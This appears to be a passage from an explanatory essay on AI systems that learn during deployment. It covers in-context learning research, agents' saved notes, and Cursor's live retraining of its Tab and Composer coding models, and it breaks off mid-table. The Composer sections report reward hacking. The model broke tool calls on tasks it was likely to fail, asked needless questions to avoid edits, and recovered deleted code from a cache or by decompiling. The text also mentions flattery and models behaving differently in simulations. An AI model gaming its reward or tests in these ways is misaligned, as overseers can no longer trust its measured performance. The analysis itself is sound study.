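In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people might not have. They looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected, and kept those that were less characteristic of human games and that they could teach to another network through examples. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles of the same types. All four improved, but with so few players and no comparison group, some of the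 improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The experiment still suggests that people can learn some of what a network has learned and use it themselves.

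## Language models that learn from their prompt without changing

The spam filter, the homeostat and AlphaZero all acquired behaviour by changing stored word counts, switch positions or weights. A language model can acquire a new function from its *prompt*, the text somebody gives it to work on, while its weights stay frozen.

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, which make up its *context*. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the context and predicts again. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 3 → 9, followed by 4 →. A capable model will answer 11, which follows the rule 2x + 3. If the pairs are 1 → 4, 2 → 7 and 3 → 10, the same weights will give 13, which follows 3x + 1. Nobody wrote either rule for this task, and the model doesn't retain either one after the prompt is gone. Learning from the prompt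 in this way is called *in-context learning*.

In the earlier notation, the input x now has two parts, the examples e and the question q:

y = f(e, q; θ)

The weights θ never change. But once someone supplies the examples e, the model computes a function of the query q alone, and different examples would have produced a different function. The model therefore acquires this behaviour while running.

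The three pairs alone don't determine the answer. The formula 2x + 3 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them, but gives 17 for an input of 4. The model answers 11 because it acquired a prior for simple rules in training.

A sceptic could say that the model has only recognised a familiar task. If a prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", a model that answers "dog" for "chien" had already learned the French words in training, and the examples only showed which task to do. In some experiments that support this view, language models did well on certain tasks even when the answers in the examples were random, so they can't have learned the right answers from those examples.

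### Learning functions that no one had shown the model

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided the problem by using no text. They took a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it from scratch on number problems. Each prompt used a new random linear function, which multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 coefficients and adds up the results. Training covered 32 million such functions. The researchers then froze the network and tested it on new ones.

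They compared it with least squares, the standard method of choosing the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, least squares needs 20 examples to get the function exactly right. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The transformer could not have done this by looking up a similar function from training, because even the best match among the 32 million would have left an error of about 0.2. In another run, the researchers trained a transformer on only 10,000 different functions. The best match would have left an error of about 0.5, but the transformer did nearly as well as before.

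They also trained separate transformers on other kinds of function:

| Kind of function | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with 17 of the 20 coefficients at zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favours few coefficients) |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, a popular tree-learning program) |
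| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a variant of gradient descent) |

The result for decision trees is less remarkable than it looks, because the transformer had trained on millions of trees of exactly the kind in the test. These trees use only the sign of each input, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it just the signs. The transformer would score lower on Chollet's measure because of its long experience with such trees.

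The learned procedure also works best on inputs like those in training. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the linear transformer's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, although least squares would still have been exact.

### Induction heads

How does a frozen network use examples at all? Researchers understand one mechanism in detail. Transformers move information between tokens through *attention heads*. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens for how well they match, then copies information mainly from the best matches. An *induction head* works with a second head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern. Take the sequence K 3 Q 8 K:

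1. The earlier head attaches to each token a label for the one before it. The 3 gets the label "after K".
2. At the final K, the induction head scores the earlier tokens by their labels and finds the 3.
3. It copies the 3 and raises its probability as the next token.

This works for any symbols, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers, so single-layer networks don't develop it.

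Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. During a short period early in training, induction heads formed and the networks abruptly became better at predicting tokens late in a text than early ones. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also came at that time. Removing the heads from small networks greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and they called that case circumstantial.

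Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. On made-up token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from real language models, though the models were small and the sequences artificial.

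Literal copying would not solve the puzzle about 4. The prompt ends with an arrow, and the earlier arrows came before 5, 7 and 9, so an induction head would favour one of those numbers. Olsson and colleagues think that the same heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, but matching 4 with 3 would give 9. To reach 11, the model needs some mechanism that infers a rule from the examples.

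### Whether the model runs gradient descent on its prompt

One proposal is that a transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt during its *forward pass*, the single run of calculations from input to output. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can exactly reproduce the effect of one step of gradient descent.

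Take the rule 2x, with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the question 3. Ordinary gradient descent would fit y = wx, starting from w = 0. With a step size of 0.2 and half the average squared error as the measure, the first step gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 2 = 1

so the prediction for 3 is 3. The attention layer never works out w. For each example, it multiplies the example's input by the question, which serves as the matching score, and then by the example's output:

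0.2 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ 2 = 3

The layer also subtracts its current prediction for each example from that example's output, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation with these remainders and adds 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, the same as a second step of gradient descent would give. Further layers move the prediction towards 6.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random problems, its weights came to match those they had worked out by hand, apart from differences that don't affect the output. So a network can learn the update rule U itself. DeepMind's researchers set out to find a learning rule by using a second network, but von Oswald and colleagues trained their network only to predict, and a learning rule appeared inside it.

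*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) raises one objection: showing that a network could run an algorithm with the right weights doesn't show that training will find those weights. The paper argues that training produces a modified form of gradient descent, which rescales the steps to suit the data.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the method is second-order rather than gradient descent. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the slope changes. In the example, the slope at w = 0 is −5 and the curvature is 2.5, so the method moves w by 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 and reaches the exact answer in one step. Both methods eventually reach the same answer, so the evidence is how fast the error falls.

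Another difficulty is that von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which ordinary transformers use to turn matching scores into proportions. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification with a version called kernel gradient descent, but the claim in its subtitle is only that transformers "may" learn this way.

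Garg and colleagues' tests show that models can learn from their prompts, whichever algorithm is responsible, so the dispute over the algorithm matters more for predicting what they will learn. If we knew that a model ran a particular algorithm on a particular measure of error, we could work out from a prompt what the model would acquire. Researchers can come close to this for linear functions, but nobody can for a prompt of ordinary text.

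### What training data do to in-context learning

If every training prompt used the rule 2x + 3, a network could store that rule in its weights and ignore the examples. Given 1 → 4, 2 → 7 and 3 → 10, it would still answer 11 for 4. When each training prompt uses a new rule, the network can lower its error only by using the examples.

Garg and colleagues found that a network trained on 1,000 different functions could do some in-context learning, and that one trained on 10,000 did almost as well as one trained on 32 million.

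Ordinary text contains both facts that recur across documents, which a model can store in its weights, and details that are new each time. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, for example, but the names of a novel's characters are not. Using labelled images, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that in-context learning depended on training data with a few common items and many rare ones. Rare items appear too seldom for the model to rely on its weights alone. In-context learning can also fade. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported small transformers that first learned from context and then came to rely on their weights after more training on the same data.

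The order and length of the training examples also matter. With 50 inputs instead of 20, Garg and colleagues' network made hardly any progress in 500,000 steps unless training began with simpler functions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

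### Agents that keep notes

What a model picks up from its context normally disappears when the session ends. Many *agents*, programs in which a language model issues commands and reads the results, preserve some of it by saving text to add to later prompts. Some save whole transcripts, while others save the model's comments on what went wrong or a procedure that worked. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved working pieces of code as skills it could reuse.

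If m is the saved text, the agent's output is

y = f(m, x; θ)

where m changes from one session to the next and θ does not. Whether such an agent is frozen depends on where we draw its boundary, as it did with Ashby's homeostat. The weights alone are frozen, but the weights and the notes together make up a system that learns. Its update rule is partly built in, because programmers decide when to save text and how much, and partly acquired, because the frozen model often decides what to write.

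Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend putting new information into this kind of memory first, and changing the weights only for patterns that prove stable. An operator can correct or delete a note without retraining, whereas changing the weights for one purpose can damage other abilities. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how well notes work compared with training.

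### Context, weights or both

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a paper dated November 2026, made that comparison. They gave an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four settings:

- 22 faults to fix in xarray, a Python code library
- 21 file-handling jobs in a simulated set of apps
- 22 measurements in a text-based science laboratory
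- 44 faulty queries to repair for a financial database

In each setting, the agent worked through the tasks one after another, in five different orders. Only its first 16 attempts at each task counted towards its score. It could then learn from these, and from further attempts at the same task, before moving on to the next task.

For in-context learning, the agent's prompt included transcripts of earlier attempts. The best of four versions kept one successful attempt per task, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. For learning in its weights, the agent updated a small set of added weights with one of two rules, GRPO or SDPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that makes attempts more likely if they scored above their group's average. SDPO trains the model to predict what it would have predicted if it had also seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback.

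These were the average success rates, using the best context version throughout:

| What changes | Code library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
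| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone added 20.6 points and GRPO alone added 8.2. The context agent beat the unchanged one in all 20 combinations of setting and task order, so the benefit of context is solid for this model. The evidence for combining the two is weaker. Adding GRPO to the best context version raised the mean by only 2.2 points and made the agent worse at the app tasks. When the transcripts included failed attempts, adding GRPO helped more, with a gain of 6.3 points and an improvement in all 20 combinations.

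The transcripts saved the agent from rediscovering the same things. In the app setting, it almost stopped looking up documentation. But it also skipped checks that each new task still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first.

One of the app tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, an agent that learned only in context asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. An agent that also used GRPO worked out the correct share of $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. The first agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and the second in all 16. These results come from a single task in a single order, but GRPO increased checking in all four settings. A plausible reason is that GRPO rewards results, while a transcript of a quick success gives the agent an example of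 working quickly. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether the extra checks caused the extra successes.

The results come from one fairly small model and short series of tasks. The two update rules also received different amounts of practice and training, so the table compares complete methods and can't show which learning principle is better.

### What a test of the weights leaves out

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing lets the test results carry over to the model people use. But in the table above, the agents with 28.8 and 49.4 per cent success had identical weights. Someone who tested the model with an empty memory would have badly underestimated what it could do after a couple of dozen tasks.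 Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues complain more generally that evaluators treat AI systems as finished at release, although in-context learning and memory features are already widely used.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI dated June 2026, place this within a larger problem. They use *non-model gains* for improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model, and they describe three kinds:

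- *Inference gain* comes from more computing during use. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- *Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
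- *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data.

Agents' notes fit best under systems gain. All three kinds of gain make it hard for a developer to find out before release what a model will be able to do, because other people will keep finding better ways to use it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release, and they want companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model to take some responsibility for the risks.

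They consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit, since Big Sleep and similar successes relied on leading models. They reply that gains from outside the model let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the upper limit doesn't rise. Mirtaheri and colleagues' figures partly support both sides. Transcripts more than tripled the success rate in the laboratory but added only about 4 points on the database, where something other than missing experience was evidently holding the model back.

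Text notes are easier to oversee than changed weights because anyone can open the file, read what the agent has stored, and delete a line.

The advantage shrinks as the notes accumulate. The 76,000 tokens that one agent could keep in the comparison come to perhaps 55,000 words, or nearly four hours of reading. A company with 1,000 such agents would need about 500 people to read everything once in a working day. Operators can limit the quantity, and Abbas and colleagues propose rules on what an agent may write, the source of each note, and when it expires. They call memory without such rules "uncontrolled persistence". Sharing notes increases the risk, because one bad note can then reach many agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that even goals and values could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory, though this is a possibility rather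 than a reported case.

Reading every note would still not be enough to predict what the agent will do. The transcripts in the comparison recorded tasks done correctly, so a reviewer would have had little reason to remove them, but they made the agent check its work less. The effect of memories also depended on the setting where the agent used them. Mirtaheri and colleagues moved the memories of agents that had used both context and GRPO into other settings. Transferred memories improved the agent's work on the code library, whichever of the other three settings they came from, but always made it worse at the app tasks.

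So operators have to test the model with its notes in place, and test it again as the notes change. Abbas and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of requests through successive versions of a system and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from asking a person to acting alone. If 14 of 200 requests produce a different type of outcome, the drift is 7 per cent, and those 14 are the ones to inspect. The count misses changes within a type, such as the system asking for $31.25 when it should have asked for $29.75.

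Deleting a model's notes fully undoes their effect only if its weights have stayed frozen. When Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the memory from an agent that had also trained with GRPO, its success rate on code-library tasks it had already seen fell from 43.8 to 32.1 per cent. That was still well above the untrained model's rate, because part of what the agent had learned was now in its weights.

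## A coding assistant retrained on its users every few hours

In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, a grader scored the agent's attempts and the update rule changed the agent's weights according to the scores. The makers of the code editor Cursor have done this on a much larger scale with two systems, using their customers' reactions instead of a grader. *Tab* suggests a programmer's next edit, and *Composer* is an agent that carries out instructions by reading files, changing them and running commands. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the posts that explain the method use the old name.

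The checkpoint that answers a user is frozen, and the learning happens between releases. Cursor changes the weights based on how users react to one checkpoint, then releases the next a few hours later. One programmer's keystrokes can therefore very slightly change the weights that everybody else gets, whereas in Graham's spam filter a user's verdicts changed only that user's own table of counts.

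### When to show a suggestion

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this came to more than 400 million requests a day. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. A wrong suggestion breaks the user's concentration, and often no model could know what the user is about to do, so Tab has to be able to show no suggestion.

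One solution is a second program that estimates the chance that the user will accept a suggestion and blocks weak ones. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had such a filter. It was a simple statistical formula with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the estimated chance was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's developers wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so they used reinforcement learning.

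Suppose they want a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is +0.15, so showing it is better than staying silent. At 20 per cent the expected reward is −0.05, so silence is better. Any threshold t can be set by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Copilot's 15 per cent threshold would need rewards of 0.85 and −0.15.

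The company set the threshold, and the model learned to judge when a suggestion meets it. No code calculates p. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model forms an internal estimate of it, but they leave that to the training. An engineer could log Copilot's score and compare it with what users then did, whereas Tab's estimate, if it has one, is somewhere in its weights. The reward in actual use is more complicated than the example because it also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it jumps to another place in the code.

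### Why old data mislead the update

Tab's update rule is a *policy gradient* method, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model chooses its actions partly at random. It works properly only with data from the version of the model that the developers are updating.

For example, suppose the model can show either suggestion A, which earns 0.05 on average, or suggestion B, which earns 0.35. The current version shows A 90 times in 100 and B 10 times, so A earns 4.5 in total and B earns 3.5. The method corrects for how often each suggestion is shown by dividing its total by the probability of showing it. That gives 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5 for A and 3.5 ÷ 0.1 = 35 for B, so the update correctly favours B.

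Suppose the next version shows each suggestion half the time. If the developers reuse the old data, they will divide by the new probabilities and get 4.5 ÷ 0.5 = 9 for A and 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7 for B. The update will then favour the worse suggestion. Developers who kept the old probabilities could correct for this, but the correction becomes unreliable as the versions diverge. The old data also contain nothing about suggestions that only the new version would make.

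The developers have to release each version to find out how to improve it. They needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day.

The company reports that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative rise and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. With a starting rate of 30 per cent, for example, 100 suggestions would have brought 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, and the new model's 79 would bring about 30 and 49. If so, users got as much help as before with fewer interruptions. The reward encouraged this result, and we can infer little from it about whether the suggested code got better.

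### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's live training came later. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards.
3. The update rule adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The company runs its tests on the new version, to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything.
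5. If the results are good, the company releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours. One test is CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from coding sessions by the company's engineers.

Coding agents train mostly in simulations, which work well because one computer can imitate another almost perfectly. Users are much harder to imitate, which is one reason to train on real sessions. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and then behaves differently.

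Live training can only refine a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further on code, then on simulated tasks. The CursorBench score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Cursor did not name Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and there was some backlash when users discovered the base model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

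Simulation also gives less noisy evidence. A simulator can set the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a real request gets only one attempt, and a bad one spoils a user's work. The company needs such large batches because small improvements are hard to detect from single attempts. If users keep 80 per cent of one version's edits and 80.5 per cent of another's, for example, the company needs about 51,000 edits from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error.

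Only some users provide the feedback. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and editing actions only if a customer has turned Privacy Mode off. Cursor turns it on by default for Enterprise teams, so programmers at large firms may be using a model that has adapted to other people's habits.

For Composer 1.5, the company gave some users the new version and compared its results with those of the old one. Agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3 per cent less time. These figures are again the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, number of users or margin of error.

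The first figure can also rise because the agent attempts fewer risky edits. Suppose an agent makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 54, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 20. Users keep 74 per cent overall. If the agent stops attempting half of the risky edits, users keep 64 out of 80, or 80 per cent, but they end up with ten fewer useful edits. Nothing suggests that this explains the Composer 1.5 results, but the company found an agent avoiding risky edits during live training.

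### Broken tool calls

*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that the people who defined the reward did not want. Samuel saw the danger when he noted that his checkers program would learn to play give-away checkers if one sign were wrong. Cursor has described two cases from Composer's live training.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a *tool call*, which is text in a fixed format that the editor carries out. If the format is wrong, nothing happens. The company at first removed these failed calls from the training data. Composer then began to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

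The gap was that failed attempts at the task counted against the model, but broken calls didn't count at all because the company discarded them. Suppose the model makes a proper attempt at a hard task 99 times in 100 and a broken call once. Most of the proper attempts fail, so the update makes them less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely, even though no update rewarded them. No update makes them less likely again, either.

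Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke the calls deliberately, but the mechanism above could produce this behaviour without any intention. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a commentary on the post, makes a similar point. It also states that monitoring caught both hacks, but the company says so only about the second and doesn't explain how it noticed the broken calls. The company fixed the problem by keeping those calls in the data and counting them as failures.

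That did not solve the problem of bad tool calls in general. In a long task, an agent may make hundreds of calls, and one mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction from May 2026. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software goes back to that point and inserts a hint listing the available tools. It then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those it gave with the hint. SDPO, one of the two rules in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, uses much the same idea.

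### Questions in place of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. This hack was harder to fix because asking a clarifying question is sometimes the right thing to do.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but there the incentive reverses at 25 per cent, above which a suggestion pays better than silence. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive never reversed, so that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had left it alone. They don't say what the quirk was. One simple reward with this effect would punish unwanted edits without rewarding good ones. With Tab's numbers, the expected rewards would be:

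| Chance that the user wants the edit | Editing, Tab's reward | Editing, penalties only | Asking a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.65 | −0.025 | 0 |

With penalties only, asking is always better, even when the user almost certainly wants the edit.

The company noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward until the rate was stable. It has not published the change. It couldn't simply penalise every question, because real requests are often vague. The median CursorBench task description is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares it with. A small penalty per question would at least restore a threshold above which editing scores better than asking. With Tab's reward and a penalty of 0.1, for instance, the threshold would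 be a 15 per cent chance that the user wanted the edit.

The company also has separate tests for the two opposite faults. One checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another uses questions that the model should answer without changing the code.

Daily Dose of Data Science describes both hacks as cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers usually respond by adding to the measure. Composer's simulated training rewards coding style and communication, and penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. Its developers added more rewards and penalties when they saw odd behaviour, such as the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Graham's spam filter learned from data so that he could stop writing rules by hand. Cursor's developers use a learned model to write code,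 but they still write the rules for its reward by hand.

### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so each hack in effect becomes a "bug report".

The company is right that some faults only show up with real users. AI Beat points out that users don't penalise a question the way they penalise a bad edit, and a simulation with no user in it might never have revealed that. But this also counts against the company's argument, because Composer would not have learned to ask so many questions if the reward had reflected users' annoyance. A chart of the editing rate exposed the habit, and developers can draw the same chart for a simulation.

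Cursor has used monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 cheating in simulated training tasks, where no customer's work was at stake. For some of these tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct someone else's code.

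Live training can reinforce a trick only if released checkpoints use it with customers, because each update needs data from the current version. The tests before each release evidently didn't stop the assistant from asking too many questions. The harm was small here, since an unnecessary question wastes a minute and a corrected checkpoint can be released within hours.

The argument is weakest for faults that users can't see or that they enjoy. A programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw, and the company would count it as a success. People may also reward flattery, as they did before OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Composer's developer reasons that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of Composer's hacks the reward failed to capture this.

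### What outsiders can check

When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about Composer's reward, Cassano would say only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad". The reward is the main thing people wrote in this part of the system, so outsiders can't inspect either the built-in part or the learned part.

Testing from outside is difficult too, because a five-hour cycle allows four or five versions a day. A commenter on Hacker News doubted that the company could avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as the weights change, without very expensive tests, and wanted to see three to six months of use first. The worry is reasonable, because if every release made the model 0.2 per cent worse at something, too little for the tests to detect, it would lose a quarter of that ability over a month's 144 releases. The company can guard against this by comparing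 each new version with a fixed old one as well as with the previous one.

Outside commentary relies on the company's account of the live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares Composer 2.5 with GPT-5.5. But comparing finished models can't separate the effect of live training from the effects of Kimi, the extra code and the simulated tasks. To isolate the effect of live training, an outsider would need checkpoints from before and after a period of it, and the company has released neither.

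It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor trained Grok 4.5, a joint model with SpaceX's AI division, on trillions of tokens from real sessions between programmers and agents, so users' behaviour still shapes the weights. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August 2026, describes a conventional sequence of training stages before release and doesn't mention live updates.

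Longer tasks also make a short cycle harder to keep. Jackson and colleagues reported in their post that users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but expected agents to start working alone for hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. Cursor has since weighted the training of Grok 4.7 towards problems that take many hours. Users can't judge the result of an eight-hour task within a five-hour cycle, so the company would have to release less often or reward unfinished work.

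## Language models that change their own weights in use

Cursor's developers changed the weights of their coding assistant every few hours, but each checkpoint stayed frozen while it answered users. Several research systems change a model's weights as part of its work, in response to a single question, a document or a stream of claims from users.

### Why most released models stay frozen

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new changes weights that earlier abilities depend on. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and outputs w times its input. In task A, the right answer to an input of 1 is 1, which needs w = 1. In task B, the right answer to an input of 2 is 0, which needs w = 0. If the model is trained on A and then on B, w rises to 1 and then falls to 0, so the model outputs 0 on task A. If developers train it on both tasks together, the tasks push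 w in opposite directions and it settles at 0.2, which is wrong for both.

Real networks have many weights, so some setting of them often solves both tasks. With a second weight b, the output is wx + b, and w = −1 and b = 2 solve both tasks exactly. But if training on A ended at w = 1 and b = 0, gradient descent on B alone stops at w = 0.2 and b = −0.4. The answer to B is then right, but the answer to A has gone from 1 to −0.2, because the update used only B's example. *Rehearsal*, which mixes A's example back into the training, would have led to the weights that solve both.

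The other main reason is testing. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) list what builds up around a released model: a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes certification by an outside body. All of these refer to one exact set of weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write that repeating the whole evaluation after every update is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that the developers can no longer get.

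### Training on the question in hand

*Test-time training* avoids lasting damage by discarding the new weights. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for programs that classify photographs. Because a new photograph has no label, the program rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees and takes a few steps of gradient descent on predicting the rotation. Then it classifies the photograph with the changed weights. The two tasks share most of their layers, so adapting those layers to predict the rotation of a foggy photograph tends to help the program classify it too.

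Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024, using the ARC puzzles that François Chollet designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, their software did the following:

1. It held back one of the example pairs and treated it as the question, then did the same with each of the others.
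2. It made more exercises by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours.
3. It trained a small set of added weights on these exercises.
4. It answered the real question and discarded the added weights.

With this method, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53 per cent of the puzzles in ARC's public validation set. The released weights never change, so changes made for one puzzle cannot harm the model's performance on the next. But each answer comes from temporary weights that nobody has tested.

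### Training data that the model writes

SEAL keeps its changes. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues described it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their main experiment, the model had to absorb a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it:

1. The model reads the passage and writes out some of its implications.
2. Ordinary gradient descent trains the model on that text.
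3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to good scores.

Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers. Adding the model's own text raised this to 39.7 per cent, and the reinforcement learning in step 4 raised it to 47.0 per cent, slightly higher than with text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The model had therefore learned to write better training text for itself, though people still wrote the update rule and supplied the questions used to judge that text. As SEAL trained on more passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

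### Editing weights without training

SEAL's model writes its own training material, but gradient descent computes the changes to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed gradient descent and had a model write the new values itself. The paper is a preprint dated 19 November 2026, so its results have not yet been peer reviewed or replicated.

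The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights in 64 layers. Each session began with a message telling the model that the weights it was about to edit were its own, and asking it to get better at competition mathematics by changing them. The paper presents this as a model improving itself by its own reasoning, but people had written a good deal of the procedure:

| Fan and colleagues supplied | The model chose |
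|---|---|
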